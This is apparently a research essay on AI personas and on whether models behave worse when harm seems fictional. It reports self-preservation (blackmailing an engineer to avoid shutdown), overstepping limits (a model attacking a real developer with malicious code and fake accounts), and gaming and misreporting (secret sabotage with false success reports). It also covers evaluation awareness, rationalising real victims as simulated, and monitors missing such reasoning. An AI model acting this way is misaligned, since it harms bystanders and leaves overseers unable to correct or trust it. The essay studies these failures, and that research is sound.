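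A model with a strong evil vector produces a lot of text about power. In answer to some questions, it expresses a wish for domination and a desire to "surveil and suppress". *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts evil answers into four kinds, taken from the psychologist Baumeister: harm as a means to something else, harm from wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and ideals were rare, so most of the answers showed harm as a means or harm for pleasure. Only harm as a means looks much like ambition, so a high score for evil could reflect either ambition or sadism.

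That study also found that most of the change in these vectors happens early in pre-training. The model therefore has some representation of an evil character long before anyone trains it to be an assistant, as one would expect from the persona selection model. The study doesn't show how long the model would keep acting as such a character once something had brought it out.

### How a persona fades in conversation

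*The Assistant Axis* provides a way to follow a character through a conversation. Its researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. Each role had five prompts and answered 240 questions, for 1,200 replies in all. They averaged the activations for each role, after discarding replies in which the model hadn't really taken the part, and compared them with the model's activations when it answered as itself:

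$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

This difference is the Assistant Axis, and a reply far along it comes from something like the usual Assistant. The direction along which the roles differed most from one another was similar to this axis. The evaluator and the consultant were near the Assistant end. In two of the three models, the narcissist was among the roles least like the Assistant.

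They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Helping with code or writing kept the model close to the Assistant, while talking about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved it away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was earlier in the conversation.

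In one example, the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. At first it moved far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice freely. Questions about the character's background moved it further into the role. But each time it answered a practical question, such as how a hobby trader should do research, it moved back towards the Assistant. By the end, it refused in half of the reruns to answer a question about getting a fake passport, although it had answered every earlier unethical request.

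An ambitious, ruthless character that turns helpful whenever someone asks a practical question, such as how to lay out a spreadsheet, has an odd weakness, because ambitious people spend most of their day on practical questions.

The fading seems fairly general. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a persona became steadily less faithful to it over long dialogues. Their Big Five traits moved towards those of the same model with no persona, particularly when the dialogue had a goal, and their answers to unsafe requests became safer. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of simulated customers, likewise describes models as tending to slip back into the Assistant's voice when they are given a persona only once, at the start.

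The character may fade because the model's replies are each a little milder than the persona calls for. If every line is further evidence of who is speaking, fully villainous replies should strengthen the character, but milder ones gradually build up evidence for somebody milder. *The Assistant Axis* mentions a simpler explanation from earlier work, that models pay less attention to the opening instruction as the conversation moves away from it.

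If that explanation is right, an operator who wants a villain can probably make the character last by repeating the instruction. *Back in Style* leaves the effect of such reminders to future research. The fading gives some protection against a character that appears by accident, but much less against one that someone deliberately maintains.

### Keeping the Assistant in place

Developers can also use the axis to hold a model in its usual character. The method, called activation capping, leaves the model alone while it is close enough to the Assistant and pushes it back when it isn't:

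$$h' = h - v \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer of the network, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed along it. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. If the activation is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it drops to 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of $v$ and brings it back to 5.

The best settings apply the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They cut the rate of harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get round safety training by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of maths, knowledge, emotional intelligence and following instructions hardly changed. With the cap, Qwen was still willing to play the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

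The cap measures distance from the Assistant, not ruthlessness. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, although the demon gives far more harmful answers. A villain who stays close to the Assistant is more worrying. Consultants, analysts and lawyers are all near the Assistant end, and a patient, well-mannered schemer might be too. The harmful personas tested were mostly conspicuous ones, such as an extremist who promotes violence, so the tests don't show whether the cap would catch such a schemer. The three models were also much less capable than frontier models, and none of them used written reasoning.

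### Training a character into the weights

A prompted villain may fade because the model's weights still favour the Assistant. Character training can change which character the weights favour. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used it to give three small models 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur who hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

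For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered in character, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those as well. This last stage lets the model fill in details that the statements leave out.

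The researchers tested how firmly the models held their characters by telling them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that had only a persona prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant, whereas the trained models mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models, and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the reflections and self-conversations.

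Training can make a character withstand the two things that most easily undo a prompted one: an order to stop acting and a page of text in the Assistant's voice. But the researchers averaged these scores over all 11 characters, and the classifier judged only how an answer sounded. Maiya and colleagues say the training changes manner more than content. For example, a loving model and a sarcastic one both refuse to say where to buy steroids, but in very different tones.

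One result hints that the saboteur's character went beyond tone. Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions dropped from 59.2% to 41.9% after it learned to be the saboteur, while the loving version stayed at 58.4%. The statements for the saboteur call for misleading advice, and many of its training answers were subtly wrong, so the model may have sabotaged its answers to the science questions, or it may just have learned some false things. It had nothing to gain either way, so the result is not evidence about whether a trained character would pursue power.

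### Training a good character

Anthropic has tried the opposite on much larger models. Its older Claude models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the training answers also explained why the AI was behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

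A much smaller set of examples, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, did just as well, even though the AI never has to resist temptation itself. It had 3 million tokens, against 85 million in the largest set of direct examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. But the quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to match the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

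Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, neither of which mentioned the test scenarios. With a large set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easy test. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

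Kutasov and colleagues use training examples in which an instruction to stop at nothing is followed by an answer that behaves well anyway. According to them, adding the instruction makes the training reduce misconduct more, because the instruction would normally have made the model behave worse. A good answer counts for more when the prompt asked for a bad one, just as we learn more about Jonas's honesty if he tells the truth after his boss has ordered him to lie. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, pairing a bad answer with an instruction to be evil so that the answer can be attributed to the instruction.

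However, the good character did not always hold. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Opus 4.5 behaved much better, but even it gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Part of Anthropic's training had apparently taught the model what Claude is like without fully getting it to identify as Claude. This might matter for Vending-Bench, which calls every model Charles Paxton. Rerunning the simulation with the model's own name would be an easy way to find out.

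Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less optimistic. Lindsey said that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same problem with their direct examples, which nearly eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left it more prone to misconduct in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5. The effects of their better methods generalised further, but they tested most of these methods on older or smaller models, while Lindsey could judge by later ones.

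Good conduct can carry over to some extent beyond the conditions it was trained in. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents designed short training runs to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test held back from training, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But reducing a fault that a benchmark can measure is a more modest aim than giving a model a good character.

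### Whether bad character spreads more easily than good

Training on 36 questionnaire answers made a model Machiavellian, but it took 3 million tokens of careful advice to make one reliably decent. This isn't a fair test of whether vice is easier to teach, because the 36 answers changed what models said about imaginary situations, while the advice had to stop a model from taking a particular action in a long and tempting scene.

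The "light" models of Lulla and colleagues allow a better comparison, because they had the same training as the dark ones with the answers reversed. They averaged 1.89 on the Short Dark Triad. The paper gives 2.73 as the score for untrained models, but its figures for the three traits average 2.51. Starting from 2.51, the light models moved about 41% of the way to the lowest possible score, and the dark ones about 49% of the way to the highest. Starting from 2.73, the light models moved a slightly larger share of the way than the dark ones. At least on this questionnaire, training on good answers generalized about as easily as training on bad ones. Maiya and colleagues also used the same character training method for good and bad characters, and the saboteur's preferences changed in roughly the opposite way to the loving model's.

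In other experiments, models clearly shifted more easily in one direction, toward good behavior in some cases and bad behavior in others. A small amount of good training undid most of the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and a few practical questions weakened the information broker. Both models were returning to the Assistant that their developers had trained. In the blackmail scenarios, by contrast, Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations from pre-training about how an AI in such a story behaves. Such AIs often come from science fiction and often behave badly.

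Perhaps the character that spreads most easily is the one the situation already suggests. Researchers could test this by training models on matched sets of good and bad examples, then placing each model in a dull office scenario and in a thriller. If the idea is right, a model playing Jonas through a year of sales reports would slowly turn into a helpful colleague, whatever its prompt said about ambition. The same model might stay ruthless much longer if the year began with a leaked memo and a fight over who would succeed the chief executive.

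## Whether the behaviour changes when the consequences seem real

A model playing a ruthless Jonas could hurt someone long before the character had time to fade. Suppose the model can send real emails and is about to send one blaming Marta for a mistake she didn't make, when it learns that Marta is a real person who will lose her job. If the ruthlessness was only a performance, misconduct should become less common once the harm seems real, because the model has no aim of its own to hurt anyone. If the model has taken on the character's aims, or if its task still requires getting Marta out of the way, misconduct should stay about as common. It could even become more common if the model behaves well mainly when it suspects a test, because that reason disappears once it decides there is no test.

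A model that doubts its situation is real can treat it as a game, where cheating has no consequences, or as an exam, where cheating is unwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, therefore looks for two kinds of awareness, which can occur together. Simulation awareness is recognising that the surroundings are artificial. Evaluation awareness, which AISI defines more narrowly than usual, is recognising that someone is testing whether the model acts as intended.

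### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where each model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, although nobody had told them to be ruthless. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that other scenarios in the study involved corporate espionage and murder, and that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests, partly through the training described in *Teaching Claude Why*. The blackmail rates therefore describe models of that time.

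The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It committed blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. This appears to be strong evidence that models behave well mainly when they suspect a test.

But the model's own conclusions determined which group each run fell into, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Suppose that the model happens to start carefully in half of 100 runs and hastily in the other half. In the careful runs, it concludes that the scenario is a test 80% of the time and resorts to blackmail 5% of the time. In the hasty runs, those rates are 10% and 65%. Within each half, the blackmail rate is the same whatever the model concludes.

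| Stated conclusion | Careful runs | Hasty runs | Expected blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a test | 40 | 5 | 5.25 | 12% |
| It is real | 10 | 45 | 29.75 | 54% |

In this invented example the model's belief has no effect, yet the gap is nearly as wide as the one Anthropic found. Something like this could easily have happened in Anthropic's experiment. Claude often concluded that it was in a test because the scenario seemed built to tempt it into blackmail, and a model that has noticed the temptation has already recognised blackmail as the wrong answer. The model could also have settled on an action first and then described the situation to suit it.

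A later scenario shows no sign of the same pattern. Lynch and colleagues made Gemini 3.1 Pro the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the message history in the workspace showed that Gemini had objected and lost the argument. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by making the procedure do nothing and then reporting success.

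In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues call this weak evidence either way, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But Claude Opus 4 engaged in misconduct in 6.5% of the runs where it suspected a test, and at that rate we would expect less than one case of sabotage among Gemini's 12.

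### Changing what the model thinks about the situation

To find out whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, an experimenter has to change only that belief. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues altered what models' written reasoning said about being evaluated. Covert misconduct became less common when the reasoning treated the situation as a test of alignment, and more common when it did not. The same year, Anthropic used steering to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and misconduct rose moderately in some cases.

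This is better evidence than the blackmail figures that suspicion of a test can restrain a model, but it is still imperfect. Steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the intended trait. For example, Llama accepted more harm whether it was steered towards dark features or away from them. Rewriting a model's reasoning also adds words the model would not have produced, and those words may suggest a different kind of speaker as well as a different situation.

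Both experiments concern exams, so neither tested what happens when a model that has been acting as if in a game learns that it is dealing with a real person. AISI came across such a case by accident in the summer of 2026.

### An exercise that reached a real person

AISI tested how well models could break into computer networks by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

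In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted harmful code to the software project of a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when AISI first disclosed the incident in August, it did not know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the model had believed in a fictional scenario.

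The exercise itself may have led the model to misbehave. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly ruled out the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack through the forbidden network. Under the goals view, trouble is to be expected when a model is under pressure to finish a task it can't finish by fair means.

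Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own records, and describes four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each case, Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained access to other people's systems all four times. The false information partly excuses what it did. AISI wanted to know whether telling the model the truth would have changed its behaviour.

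### Telling the model that the person is real

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduced the results in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full. When a model's record of its work on a long task grows too long to process, software replaces the record with a summary, and the model carries on from that. The researchers produced such a summary from the record of the worst run, as it stood just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real human with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

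Starting from each version of the summary, the researchers let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it questions such as whether continuing would harm a real person. During the task, another program without internet access invented realistic responses to the model's actions. Each model did the task 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to 16 pieces, for a total of 225 runs per model.

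Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when questioned, that the attack would harm real people and was outside the exercise. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others. "Continuing" covers preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so the rates don't refer only to completed acts.

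Every replay began when the model was already far into the attack, which limits what can be concluded from the unchanged rate. The result still seems to be the hardest one for the performance view to explain, since the model had been given information that should have ended any performance. But according to XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations, recognising harm early made attacks less likely, and models almost never stopped once they had begun. If a model infers its character from the text so far, as the persona selection model suggests, then 16 facts about the developer also had to outweigh a long account of an agent that had decided to go after him. The same facts might have had more effect at the start of the task.

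The researchers also tried adding a section to the model's notes that told it not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, but this instruction was more effective at preventing attacks than 16 facts about a stranger had been.

### How the model explained what it was doing

In the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting personas, as though AISI had invented them. To check whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers asked the model if the developer was real, collected its reasons for saying no, and listed 15 kinds that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the developer used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers do too. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the model itself was released in June 2026. In 17%, it used the circular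 argument that the developer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never let anyone attack a stranger.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They point out that every invalid reason they found supported the idea that the developer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was in fact real, so bad arguments were bound to be easier to find for the claim that he was simulated. A fairer test would use an invented developer, with plenty of signs that he is invented, and check whether the model's mistakes still support that claim.

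Two other findings support them better. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models, so the mistakes don't come from a lack of ability. When the researchers asked the same question after each step of the task, the model said more and more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence didn't justify this. Similarly, people who have done something doubtful tend to become surer that it was fine.

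This reverses the connection found in the blackmail study. Claude Opus 4 mostly behaved well when it said that it was in a test, while Mythos 5 attacked a target that it said was simulated. Although these statements are similar, Opus 4's was about being examined and Mythos 5's was about nobody getting hurt. Mythos 5's statements may have been excuses for something it was going to do anyway, rather than a cause of its conduct.

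Models also sometimes describe real situations as simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in real internal use. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day would have dozens of cases a day in which an agent may act on real files while reasoning that they are fake. It would therefore be unwise to dismiss bad conduct in a test because the model said it was only a simulation.

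### Whether newer models behave better or only notice more

To check whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers wrote 100 other fully simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. When a model made no such attempt, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
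|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

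The Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, while OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is not very reassuring because it mostly stopped when something got in its way. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because, in 153 of its 200 runs, it ran out of room for more text before it had used all its turns.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped the newer Claude models do better, while AISI can't rule out that they were being careful because they recognised a test. The newer models considered that someone might be testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The figures from these simulations fit both explanations. The models should be just as restrained in a real job if training explains the improvement, but they might not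 be if test awareness does.

GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which was correct, since a language model was generating them. It still attacked in 32% of runs. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of such activity than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. So noticing that a situation is artificial doesn't reliably make a model behave. Perhaps Astra treated the exercise as a game and would have left a real developer alone. But the attacks went beyond its instructions, and a model that breaks rules when it thinks nothing is at stake could do real harm if it is wrong.

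Few models were as sure as Astra. All the others described the internet services they reached as real more often than as simulated, but they often did both in the same run. Saying that a model "believed it was real" is therefore a simplification, even for a single run.

### Being told, believing and caring

A model that goes on harming someone after reading that the person is real could be failing in several ways. A model about to send an email blaming Marta, for example, might give little weight to the message that she is real, because the message comes in a summary or a stray note and the instructions say something else. It might conclude that "Marta is a real person" is just the kind of line a test would include. It might accept that she is real but not consider this when it writes the email. Or it might be fully aware of this and send the email anyway.

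AISI's replays partly separate these. Mythos 5 had been told, and it usually answered correctly when asked, but that doesn't prove that the belief affected what it did during the task. Kocielnik and colleagues found that most models' stated intentions in one conversation predict little about their behaviour in another, and in AISI's replays the question and the task were also separate continuations of the same record. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In a large share of cases, the model seems never to have considered the developer.

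The rest is closer to not caring, or not caring enough. In one passage of its reasoning, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion, told itself to be careful, and went ahead because the set-up was "presumably staged". Someone indifferent to strangers wouldn't have needed that excuse, so the model appears to have had some concern for real people, which it then put second to the task or rationalised away. Fable 5 did something similar in the vending-machine simulation when it ruled out price-fixing and later described it in more respectable terms.

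An ordinary office task can produce the same mixture. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company mislead his investors. It had read the line in the accounts that showed $35,000 going to the founder personally, and it replaced that line with something vaguer when he asked. It balked only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem at once and refused to send the investors the false figure. The model's ability to recognise the problem can't have differed much between the two runs.

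Each failure needs a different remedy. Clearer labels on real systems would help a model that has not been told the system is real, but not one that reads the labels and finds reasons to dismiss them. AISI's 16 additions were in effect a set of very clear labels.

### What carries over to a ruthless persona

The models in the AISI replays and in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios were not given villainous characters. These tests show what models do in their default character, or something close to it, when a task goes badly. The results still matter for the performance view, which relies on the default character to stop playing the villain when the harm would be real. If the Assistant, without a villain to play, can read that a stranger is real, say that harming him would be wrong and go ahead anyway, we can't count on it to stop playing a villain in the same situation.

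However, the models were playing roles to some extent. A hacking exercise casts the model as an attacker, who is supposed to deceive and break in. Mythos 5's conduct is therefore more like role play that exceeded its limits than it first appears, and a poor guide to how a model would treat a stranger while answering letters. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they have no evidence about settings other than cybersecurity. Gemini worked out from old messages what sort of colleague it had been and then acted as that colleague might. Its character had a grievance, although no prompt called it ruthless.

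These cases also show little desire for power. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely reasoning about how to finish the task, though they say its motive is hard to establish. It tried to control what a developer did because he was an obstacle to getting the answer to a puzzle. That fits the view that goals drive such behaviour, and it is very different from ambition in the everyday sense.

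A ruthless persona would presumably work mainly by making the model care less about Marta. "You will do anything for this job" implies that she doesn't matter, not that she is fictional, so news that she is real gives the model no reason to stop. But a model playing an open villain has less need for the excuse that its victims are simulated, and might simply write down what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid excuses can hide misconduct from a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents for that reason. A self-declared villain could therefore be more dangerous to Marta but easier to catch, though this is a guess that an experiment could test.

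Such an experiment would cross the two conditions. Some runs would use a ruthless persona and some a neutral one, and within each group the model would have reason to think the victim real in half the runs and fictional in the other half. If $m$ is the rate of misconduct, the part of the persona's effect that disappears when the victim seems real is

$$\Delta = (m_{\text{ruthless, fictional}} - m_{\text{neutral, fictional}}) - (m_{\text{ruthless, real}} - m_{\text{neutral, real}})$$

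Suppose the ruthless persona misbehaves in 70% of fictional runs and the neutral one in 20%, a gap of 50 points. If the rates fall to 15% and 10% when the victim seems real, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so $\Delta$ is 45 points and nearly all of the ruthless persona's extra misbehaviour was performance. If they fall only to 60% and 10%, the gap is still 50 points, so $\Delta$ is zero and the persona adds as much misbehaviour as in fiction. The ruthless persona's rate drops in both cases, so someone who looked only at that rate could easily mistake the second drop for a sign that the persona holds back when the victim seems real.

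The hard part is making the victim, Marta, seem real. A blunt statement that she exists may make a model more suspicious, because office workers are seldom told that a colleague exists. Ordinary details about her would work better, along with a check on the model's internal state to see whether it had registered them. The experimenter should also vary when the model learns about Marta, since a model playing a villain might behave quite differently if it learns before drafting the email than if it learns just before sending it.
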